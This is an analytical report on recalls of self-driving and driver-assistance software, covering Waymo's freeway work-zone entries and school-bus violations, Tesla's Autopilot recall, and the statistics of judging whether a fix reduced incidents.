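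Waymo gave two causes for the Bay Area events, and either or both could apply to a given car. One was that the software failed to recognise the work zone, which requires it to detect the cones and infer from a row of them that the lane beyond is closed. The other was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Planning software typically compares possible paths by their estimated risk, so it can rate an empty lane behind cones as the safest option when a vehicle ahead brakes sharply. Waymo did not say which hazards its cars were avoiding or how many of the seven cars each cause affected.

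These causes need different repairs. Better recognition won't stop a car from entering a work zone it has already identified, and giving more weight to staying out only helps if the software detects that the lane is closed.

The June update addressed both. It improved recognition of work zones and prioritized avoiding them over other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one, which should limit the harm if the other changes fail. Outside the car, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. In the filing NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo had promised only improvements in and around work zones. The amended version of 2 July lists the changes but contains no test results.

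Waymo installed the software from 16 to 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The return was probably gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as new on 29 July.

### Whether the problem was local to Phoenix

All the freeway cars used the same generation of driving system, so if it failed to recognise closures in Phoenix, it might also fail to recognise them in California. Yet Waymo's cars were still on Bay Area freeways four weeks after the committee's first meeting.

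Waymo could reasonably reply that the Phoenix and Bay Area events looked different. The Phoenix cars had missed ramp signs for planned closures, so better information about closures seemed to address the problem directly. The Bay Area cars drove between cones, in some cases perhaps for an unrelated reason. A halt in every city from 20 April would have prevented the May events only if it had still been in force. Waymo had tied the end of the restriction to operational measures and had not mentioned new software, so it might have resumed freeway driving in California before 18 May.

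Even so, by imposing a restriction only in Phoenix, Waymo treated a general hazard as a local one. Six cars had failed to recognise that part of a freeway was closed, which can happen wherever road crews work. Engineers could have checked for the problem in other cities without halting freeway trips everywhere. They could have searched the logs from those cities for cars that had nearly entered a work zone, and altered the Phoenix scenes in simulation to resemble closures elsewhere. If they had found no problem, the local restriction would have been easier to defend. Waymo's chronology of the recall mentions neither step, although it is brief and may leave things out.

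### Closed lanes again in the autumn

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, citing the company's recall documents, that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. NHTSA's crash reporting order does not cover such events when there is no physical contact, so the public has this count only because Waymo filed a recall.

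Three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. It drove briefly on the shoulder before police blocked it.

The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a work zone. On that description, the improvement would not have helped on Interstate 280 unless the car had mistaken the police operation for a work zone. Waymo had fixed the behaviour only in the setting where the problem was found, whereas a broader fix would have covered police controlling traffic anywhere on a freeway.

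California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesman said the latest incidents had come after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with eleven in under six weeks.

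On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on the remedy. Waymo filed a separate recall that day over officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the fleet for that problem on 6 November.

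The June update did not remove the hazard, but it may have reduced it. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These totals don't show how the rate per mile changed, because the fleet had grown and Waymo has not published how far it drove on freeways in either period. If it drove three times as far per day in the autumn, the rate fell by almost three quarters. If it drove the same distance per day, the rate fell by about a fifth. The spring total may also be incomplete, because the committee considered "other events" that the filing does not describe.

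The number of cars can also be misleading. All 13 spring entries happened on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so the total depends partly on how many reach that place before someone diverts the rest.

Waymo's first recall also followed a repeated error. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other while a truck was towing it at an odd angle. Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles in February 2024. It recalled 672 vehicles that June after a car hit a utility pole in an alley, and 1,212 in May 2025 after 16 low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A recall over stopped school buses followed in December 2025, and then the one over flooded roads. Parks notes that the June 2026 work-zone recall was the company's sixth.

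California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that its fixes work. Potter reports that the state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. For work zones, it would make sense to count closures instead of miles. By the same arithmetic as for Cruise's mileage, Waymo's cars would have to handle about 3,000 separate closures without a failure to show that the software enters fewer than one in 1,000. Ten cars passing the same closure would add little more evidence than one. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect this evidence without putting driverless cars back among road workers.

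### Restrictions, maps and software

Waymo's responses differed mainly in how quickly it could apply them and which future incidents they could prevent.

| Response | Speed in 2026 | Main cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the operating domain | The same day for the flood, and one day after the Bay Area events | Lost rides and slower routes | Every cause of the failure, wherever Waymo can tell that the restriction applies |
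| Change the maps | The same day for the flood | Constant updating | Places and closures that Waymo already has on record |
| Change the software | Four to six weeks for work zones, and up to five months for floods | Engineering, testing and the risk of new errors | Any road, if the car recognises the hazard and responds correctly |

How well a restriction works depends on the rule for when it applies. Waymo can keep its cars off all freeways because its maps show which roads are freeways, but it can't always tell that a street is about to flood, which is why the restrictions failed in Atlanta. Stopping service whenever heavy rain is forecast would be a broader restriction, but it would cancel many safe trips to avoid a few dangerous ones.

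A freeway ban may also move some of the risk to surface streets, where cars drive more slowly but encounter more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Whether the whole trip becomes safer depends on how often the car would have encountered a freeway closure, and Waymo has not published that figure.

Map changes suit hazards that stay in one place or are announced in advance, such as a road that often floods or a planned ramp closure. They can't stop the first car from entering an unannounced closure, but they could keep later cars out if Waymo blocked that stretch of road within a minute or two of the first car's mistake. Three cars entered the Burlingame closure in November, so Waymo either had no such system or had one that was too slow, unless the cars were travelling close together.

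Some repairs need changes to both maps and software. After the 2024 collision with the utility pole, Waymo added the hard edge of the alley to its map and changed its software to treat hitting a pole as more damaging. The map change protected cars in that alley, and the software change could help them near poles anywhere.

Only a software change can protect a car from a flood or closure that nobody has reported, but it is also the slowest fix, so Waymo was right to restrict driving first. Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder. In June, Waymo began reopening freeways nine days after the first cars received the update, and it has not published the evidence that convinced it the cars were ready.

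## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the San Antonio flood, but a few months earlier it had refused to restrict them around school buses. In November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Waymo instead relied on a software fix it had just installed. A year later NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix.

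All 50 states prohibit drivers from passing a school bus that has stopped with its stop arm out, a folding stop sign on the left side of the bus. The bus driver extends the arm, with red lights flashing, while children get on or off. Some of those children then cross in front of the bus, which hides them from other traffic. Vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to NHTSA figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

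### How a courtesy feature caused violations

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this courtesy feature did not send cars past stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The violations then came about in four steps:

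1. The car stopped for a school bus, or began to.
2. The new prediction method led the software to conclude that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The courtesy feature gave the car a reason to move off and clear the way.
4. The software ranked that reason above waiting for the bus, so the car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

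Waymo does not explain what the software was predicting. The software may have predicted that the bus would pull away, in which case a car waiting close by could look like an obstruction.

By this account, the release broke behaviour that used to work. A regression test that simulated a car waiting near a bus until the stop arm folded away could have caught the problem, but Waymo does not say whether it had such a test. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, argues that a new fault undermines safety claims based on past mileage, because the cars drove those miles with different software. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release. Most of the software presumably carries over between releases, so the earlier miles are still some evidence of safety, but they could not have revealed a fault that the new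 release introduced.

The first event that Waymo attributes to this fault happened on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and no ticket was issued.

In Atlanta, someone filmed a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation on 17 October, describes how the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, stopped, then turned across the front of the bus and drove down its left side. Children were getting off nearby. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were very likely.

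These could be two accounts of one event, but Waymo does not say so, and the details differ. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports a different explanation from Waymo for the Atlanta event. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. If that is right, the hidden signals would explain why the car did not wait, even if the software had not misjudged whether the car was in the way.

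Atlanta's schools recorded six violations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) obtained video of them, showing a car crossing a double yellow line at least three times to get around a bus. A car waiting behind a bus is not blocking it, so the courtesy feature seems an unlikely reason to overtake, unless the software classified the car as blocking some other priority vehicle.

### The hotfix and the recall

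In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. They found the fault and wrote a correction. On 30 October, the company decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule, and updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

The hotfix changed the ranking in the fourth step, so that keeping out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo does not mention any correction to the prediction method, so the software may still wrongly predict that the car is blocking the bus, but the car should now wait anyway. This is a sensible fix because it works even when the prediction about the bus is wrong, though it depends on the software detecting that the signals are active. The update also contained "other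 enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo does not describe.

On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school bus hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December, announced it on 5 December, and filed the recall report on 10 December. In the announcement, the company said that holding itself to the highest safety standards meant recognising "when our behavior should be better" (quoted in Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

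The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the hotfix. It therefore did not change how they drove, but it put the defect and its cause on the public record. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven were not among Waymo's 12. Some citations may not have reached the company yet, and some violations may have come after the last of the 12. But the district's count began with the school year in August, before the release had reached most of the fleet. Any violation from those first weeks would probably need another explanation, which the recall report does not include.

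### What Austin's cameras recorded

Austin had unusually good evidence because it fitted cameras to all 519 of its school buses in 2024. A contractor's software picks out possible violations, the contractor's staff check the video, and the district's police decide whether to send a ticket to the vehicle's owner. Koopman points out that in Atlanta a violation came to light only if somebody saw it. Neighbouring DeKalb County told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it had received no similar reports, which could mean that Waymo's cars stopped for school buses there or that nobody was recording them.

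The district's running total rose as follows.

| Date | Total | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | 14 | Waymo writes to the district about its software updates. |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | The district demands that Waymo stop driving at school bus hours. |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 | The district's police give this as the number of citations so far. |
| 19 December 2025 | 23 | Cars have passed buses on 11, 13 and 19 December. |
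| 12 January 2026 | 24 | A remote assistant gives a car the wrong answer. |
| 14 January 2026 | 25 | A car passes a bus on a special-needs route. |
| 25 March 2026 | 26 | A car passes a bus that has stopped to load and unload students. |

The last total adds the March violation to the 25 tickets that the Texas Tribune (2026) reported early that month. The totals may be off by one or two, because Education Week (2026) reported a total of 23 for late January.

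Five of the violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Austin ISD's lawyers concluded in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

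The complaint about speed is easier to support. Waymo did not finish installing the hotfix until 17 November, so some of the five violations may have involved cars without it. The district had understood from Waymo's letter that the updates were already in place. Slow installation cannot explain the violations from 11 December onwards, because Waymo had updated every car by then.

### Four hours with seven buses

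In early December Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the district, lent Waymo a car park and some buses for a four-hour session. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that he supplied seven buses from different manufacturers and Waymo brought two of its cars. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and was reviewing the results.

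"The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. Those violations are little evidence that the session failed, because they came within days or weeks, probably before Waymo could have released software based on the recordings.

The hotfix told the cars to wait when they detected that a bus's signals were active. Waymo's decision to spend four hours recording those signals suggests it was not confident that its cars could always recognise them. The Texas Tribune also interpreted the session as an apparent effort to improve recognition. Parked buses could supply only some of the data the software needed. They would show how the lights differ between manufacturers, but probably not how a bus looks behind other traffic or from a side street, where the lights were reportedly not visible to the car in Atlanta.

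Waymo collected this data around the time it told NHTSA that the recall remedy was complete. The two could be consistent, because Waymo had defined the defect narrowly, as a wrong decision to move off to clear the way. A car that passed a bus because it misread the lights would have a different defect but would pose the same danger to a child stepping out from behind the bus.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

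One violation after the hotfix happened in yet another way. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an NTSB preliminary report published on 3 March, reconstructs it from video.

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

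The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the meantime. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and six vehicles passed the bus in all.

In the violations that led to the recall, the car drove off because its software had determined that it was in the way. On 12 January the car stopped correctly and requested help with an uncertain situation, but the human assistant, who was supposed to prevent mistakes, wrongly answered that there were no active signals. The hotfix had given waiting for active signals priority over clearing the way, so it did not help after that answer. Engineers could have replayed every violation from the autumn on the new software with perfect results and still not discovered this problem.

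The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No". The wording may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The assistant may also have had a poor view or answered too quickly. Splitting the question, improving the picture and retraining staff would each address one of these possible causes.

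A broader repair would stop one assistant's "No" from overruling what the car's sensors detect. If the software still detected what might be a flashing light or a stop arm, it could send the question to another assistant or wait for the bus to leave. The car should need much stronger evidence to move than to stay, because moving too soon takes it past children who may be crossing, while an unnecessary wait would usually last a minute or two and annoy the drivers behind.

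In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked what role remote assistance played around stopped school buses. It also asked what criteria the software or a remote assistant could use to decide that a car might proceed.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, Education Week reported. It later added the 25 March violation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The investigation was still open in November 2026. Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the start, in 2027 or early 2028. So far, the NTSB has published a detailed account of only one violation after the hotfix, the one on 12 January, and nobody outside the investigation can say how many of the others also involved remote assistance.

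### Most incidents came after the fix

NHTSA opened its recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, nearly three quarters of the company's fleet (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

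NHTSA says it identified "a large number" of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. It has kept the total confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a small news site's summary of the filing, notes that the only visible figure is eight citations from Austin.

Austin's violations alone would not produce that majority. Of the 26 in the table, 14 came before the hotfix began to reach cars, so at most 12 came after Waymo had finished installing it. NHTSA must have counted differently or known about incidents elsewhere. Since it withheld the number of incidents Waymo reported, many of those it counted probably came from Waymo's own records. In that case, the public has seen only a small part of the problem, mostly incidents recorded by Austin's cameras.

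Although most of the incidents came after the fix, they may not have become more frequent, because NHTSA probably did not compare equal periods. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the hotfix. Suppose 40 incidents happened in those nine weeks and 60 afterwards. If the later incidents were spread over 36 weeks of school, the weekly rate fell from 4.4 to 1.7. If NHTSA stopped counting after nine weeks of school, the rate rose to 6.7. NHTSA has not published the dates needed to tell whether the rate rose or fell.

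As with freeway closures, a better measure would be exposure, here the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for this figure for each vehicle in its December 2025 request, but neither the agency nor the company appears to have published it.

Even Waymo may not know exactly how many stopped school buses its cars have met. If it relies on its software to count them, the count will leave out buses that the software failed to recognise, and a violation is most likely in those encounters. Austin's bus cameras could provide an independent check there if the district kept video of the Waymo cars that stopped as well as those that didn't.

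### Waymo's defence

In response to the query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is weak evidence for cities without cameras on their school buses, and the period includes the summer holidays.

The Austin count means more because the same camera system was running throughout. The school district recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November, then seven in total over the next 18 weeks, which included the Christmas holidays. If Waymo is right, the district recorded none during the rest of the spring term and the first months of the autumn term. This decline is the best public evidence that the cars improved, but it does not show whether they learned to wait for buses or met fewer of them, for instance because Waymo had changed their routes.

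Waymo and NHTSA may also be discussing different software. NHTSA is asking whether the November 2025 remedy was adequate, while Waymo is describing how its cars behave after a further year of updates. The remedy could have been inadequate even if later updates solved the problem. A clean record since March would be good news for children in Austin, but it would not justify Waymo's statement in December that its existing fixes were enough.

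The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety, because passing a stopped school bus rarely results in hitting a child. Austin's cameras record about 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, while other vehicles killed fewer than four children a year near school buses nationwide. A few dozen passes without a collision are therefore to be expected, even if the behaviour is dangerous. Waymo adds that its cars' sensors could still detect pedestrians while passing. This would help with a child in view, but the sensors cannot detect one hidden behind the bus.

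Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report does not include the figures. The company told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. That figure covers all driving and could be correct even if the cars were unusually bad at one rare task.

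By mid-January Waymo had received 24 of the more than 7,000 violations that Austin had issued, or about one in 290 if both counts cover the same months. Its cars would match the average driver if they made up the same share of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin. If they made up only one in 2,900, their violation rate would be ten times the average. Koopman mentions a rough estimate of about that size, but it remains a guess without data on how often Waymo's cars meet stopped school buses. Human drivers also did badly on East Oltorf Street, where five other vehicles passed the same bus.

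Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of the district's police said that about 98% of the people ticketed in the first term did not receive another ticket. In contrast, he told the Texas Tribune, "the Waymos were not learning". This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because most drivers would not be caught twice in one term even if they had learned nothing from the ticket, and Waymo's tickets are spread over a whole fleet. The fall in Austin's yearly total, from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the camera programme to about 7,000, is better evidence that people respond to tickets. But Pickford is right to expect more of a fleet than of separate drivers, since one update reaches every car.

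### The request to pause

The district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, and when it announced the recall, it said again that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

There is a reasonable argument for refusing to pause. During a pause, many of Waymo's passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians overall, a pause might have increased the danger. The pause also might never have ended, because no company could guarantee perfect compliance.

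But Waymo had options between a complete halt and normal service. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using the apps families use to track school buses to keep the cars away from the buses. Waymo could also have barred its remote assistants from sending a car past any bus that might be a school bus. These measures would have been much less of a burden than suspending service for eight hours a day. Unlike the hotfix, keeping cars away from buses would also have protected children whatever the cause of the next violation.

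The district had little power over Waymo. Texas has barred cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017, and the state's own authorisation scheme was not due to start until the end of May 2026. The district could send $300 tickets, and Pickford said that Waymo paid every one on time. Tickets for all 26 violations would have cost the company $7,800.

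## Tesla's Autopilot recall and how to test whether a fix worked

NHTSA opened a query into Tesla's Autopilot two and a half years before it opened one into Waymo's school-bus fix. The Tesla query is harder to settle because Tesla was trying to change how drivers behave. Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when necessary.

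### What 956 crashes had in common

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after crashes involving first responders. It reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry.

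In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, 13 of them fatal, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road. In the other 111, the driver had turned the wheel enough to switch off Autosteer, apparently without noticing, while the cruise control kept the car moving.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) provides evidence on driver attention. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them it was at least five seconds, enough time for a car at 70 mph to travel more than 500 feet. In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators could establish how the driver responded, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

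The drivers who crashed had still met Autopilot's requirements for staying engaged, so a driver could meet them without watching the road. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems. When a driver tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the rivals paused their steering and resumed it automatically. The agency thought Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It concluded that weak checks on drivers' engagement, in a system that seemed capable, had left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do.

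### The recall and the crashes after it

Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes in the software update:

- An optional setting lets the driver start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With this setting on, turning the wheel by accident cancels the cruise control as well as Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably.
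- Autopilot checks attention more strictly when the car approaches traffic controls away from highways.
- It monitors the driver more closely just after the driver switches it on.
- Drivers lose Autopilot for a week after it has shut itself off three or five times for inattention. The number depends on whether the car has a usable cabin camera.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the attention warning is larger and higher on the screen.

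The hazard was that a driver could stop watching while the car approached something it couldn't handle. Tesla's recall targeted only the driver's inattention. Nothing on this list helps Autopilot recognise an obstacle or keeps it off roads it can't handle.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened the recall query the same day. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and they fell into the same three groups.

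| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | With the update installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 9 |
| Loss of grip | 53 | 92 | 6 |
| Driver unknowingly switched off Autosteer | 55 | 56 | 5 |
| Total | 251 | 216 | 20 |

The lower crash rate in this table may not reflect an improvement. The 216 crashes in the middle column average about 17 a month, and the last 20 average fewer than five a month if they occurred over four and a half months, the longest period possible. But NHTSA called the 20 a preliminary count, it excluded cars that did not have the update yet, and some reports had probably not arrived. CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems* describes a separate investigation into Tesla's late filings.

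Twenty crashes don't show that the fix failed, either. Tesla's update could only make inattention rarer, so some crashes would have continued even if it worked well. For some other defects, a few failures after the repair are enough to show that it didn't work. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a query into a recall of Ford Maverick pickups after five owners complained that the rear-view camera still froze after the repair. A repaired camera shouldn't freeze at all, so even one confirmed case would be a bad sign.

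NHTSA described other concerns in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) and the information request. Owners had to opt in to the single-pull setting, and testers could change it while driving. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. If that is right, cars without a camera may have gained little from the stricter monitoring.

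The query still appears to be open. The newest document in its public file seems to be NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024), which gave Tesla until 28 August 2024 to finish its response. No closing report or upgrade to a fuller investigation seems to have followed. Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, nearly 99%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). As with Waymo's flood recall, this figure measures only how many cars received the remedy.

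Crashes have continued. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes from federal filings, all with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance package, engaged. The filings are heavily redacted, and a company may withhold the software version, so outsiders can't use such crashes to judge the recall.

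### Why this fix is hard to judge

Engineers can replay a Waymo log with new software and see whether the car now waits for the bus, but they can't use a replay to see how a driver would respond to a new warning. A more prominent warning might get drivers to look back at the road, or they might learn to satisfy it without paying attention. Drivers also adapt, so an effect in the first month may be gone by the sixth.

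The optional setting creates a selection problem. People who look through a menu for a safety feature are probably more careful than people who don't, so they would have fewer crashes even if the feature were useless. Suspensions also complicate the comparison. If the least attentive drivers lose Autopilot for a week, crashes per Autopilot mile may fall, but those drivers can still crash while driving manually. To tell whether the roads became safer, NHTSA would also need data on crashes with Autopilot off.

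Crash data also reached NHTSA unevenly. Tesla usually gets automatic notice of a crash only if an air bag or similar explosive device fires, and only about 18% of police-reported crashes involve air bags. A car with no phone signal or a broken antenna may send nothing. Most of the rival manufacturers that NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to report crashes. The update also varied between Tesla's models, and only two of them got the larger warnings, so a single average for all two million cars would combine the effects of several different fixes.

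After the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the new checks that follow activation. It also released updates outside the recall to reduce crashes from hydroplaning and in high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA asked why these updates were not part of the recall, how much Tesla had expected each one to reduce crashes, and how much it actually did.

NHTSA's most useful request was for the weekly miles driven with Autopilot on and the update installed, with Autopilot on but without the update, and with Autopilot off.

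### Rates and rare events

A rate is the count of incidents divided by the exposure, which can be miles, hours or encounters with a school bus. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) illustrates the difference between counts and rates with incidents involving self-driving cars. The monthly count rose very slightly over the years and the rate per mile fell slightly, but neither trend was distinguishable from chance.

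The incidents and miles used to calculate a rate must also cover the same driving. The same paper gives an average of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. But it warns that its incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles were driven only in California.

Even a correct rate is uncertain when events are rare. If they happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the number in $m$ miles follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly $k$ events is

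$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda m)^k e^{-\lambda m}}{k!}$$

where $\lambda m$ is the expected number. A fleet that expects four events will see none about 2% of the time and eight or more about 5% of the time, with nothing about its safety having changed. Clustered events, such as Waymo's entries into freeway work zones, vary even more.

Setting $k = 0$ gives the chance of a clean record, as in the Cruise example. After $n$ miles without an event, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

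$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three", which gives the 30 million and 300 million miles that Cruise would have needed. The bound never reaches zero, however long the clean record is.

For example, Waymo received 12 school-bus citations over about seven weeks, when its cars were driving roughly two million miles a week. That is 12 in 14 million miles, or 0.86 per million, and half that rate is 0.43 per million. By the rule of three, Waymo would need to drive $3/0.43$, or about 7 million miles, without a citation to show that the rate had at least halved. That would take three and a half weeks.

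The 7-million-mile figure treats the old rate as exact, but a count of 12 is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 6 to 21. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the requirement to about 8 million miles. A single new citation would raise the original figure from 7 million to 11 million.

The test is also harder to pass than it looks. If the fix had exactly halved the rate, Waymo would expect three citations in those 7 million miles and have only a 5% chance of seeing none. Even a fix that cut the rate by 90% would fail the test almost half the time. So neither a citation after a repair nor a month without one is enough to show whether the repair worked.

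For fatal crashes, the test requires an impractical number of miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles. Halving a rate of one per 100 million gives one per 200 million, and demonstrating that would take 600 million miles without a death. At two million miles a week, that is nearly six years. Waymo now drives over four million miles a week by its own account, so it would need almost three years. By then the company would have replaced the software many times, so the test would cover a mixture of versions.

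### What distorts a before-and-after comparison

Companies usually make fixes after a run of incidents, which is often partly bad luck. Suppose a company operates in 100 equally risky cities that each average four incidents a quarter. By chance, about five of them will have eight or more in any one quarter. If the company sends a fix only to those five, their incidents will probably fall by about half the next quarter even if the fix does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The best protection is to measure the old rate over a period that did not prompt the fix. NHTSA's review of Autopilot covered more than five years, so this effect matters less there than it would for a fix made after one bad month.

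Reporting also changes over time. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Tesla had released a software update early in 2022. Reports fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026 (TMTPost, *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查*, 2026).

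Owners complain more when a problem is in the news, and some who have complained once won't do it again. That could explain part of the fall in complaints, but probably not all of it, because the fall was so large. NHTSA also considered severity and found that the cars stayed in their lanes and did not end up much closer to the vehicle behind. The agency had reasonable grounds to close the case, but it isn't possible to tell from the complaints how much the 2022 update contributed.

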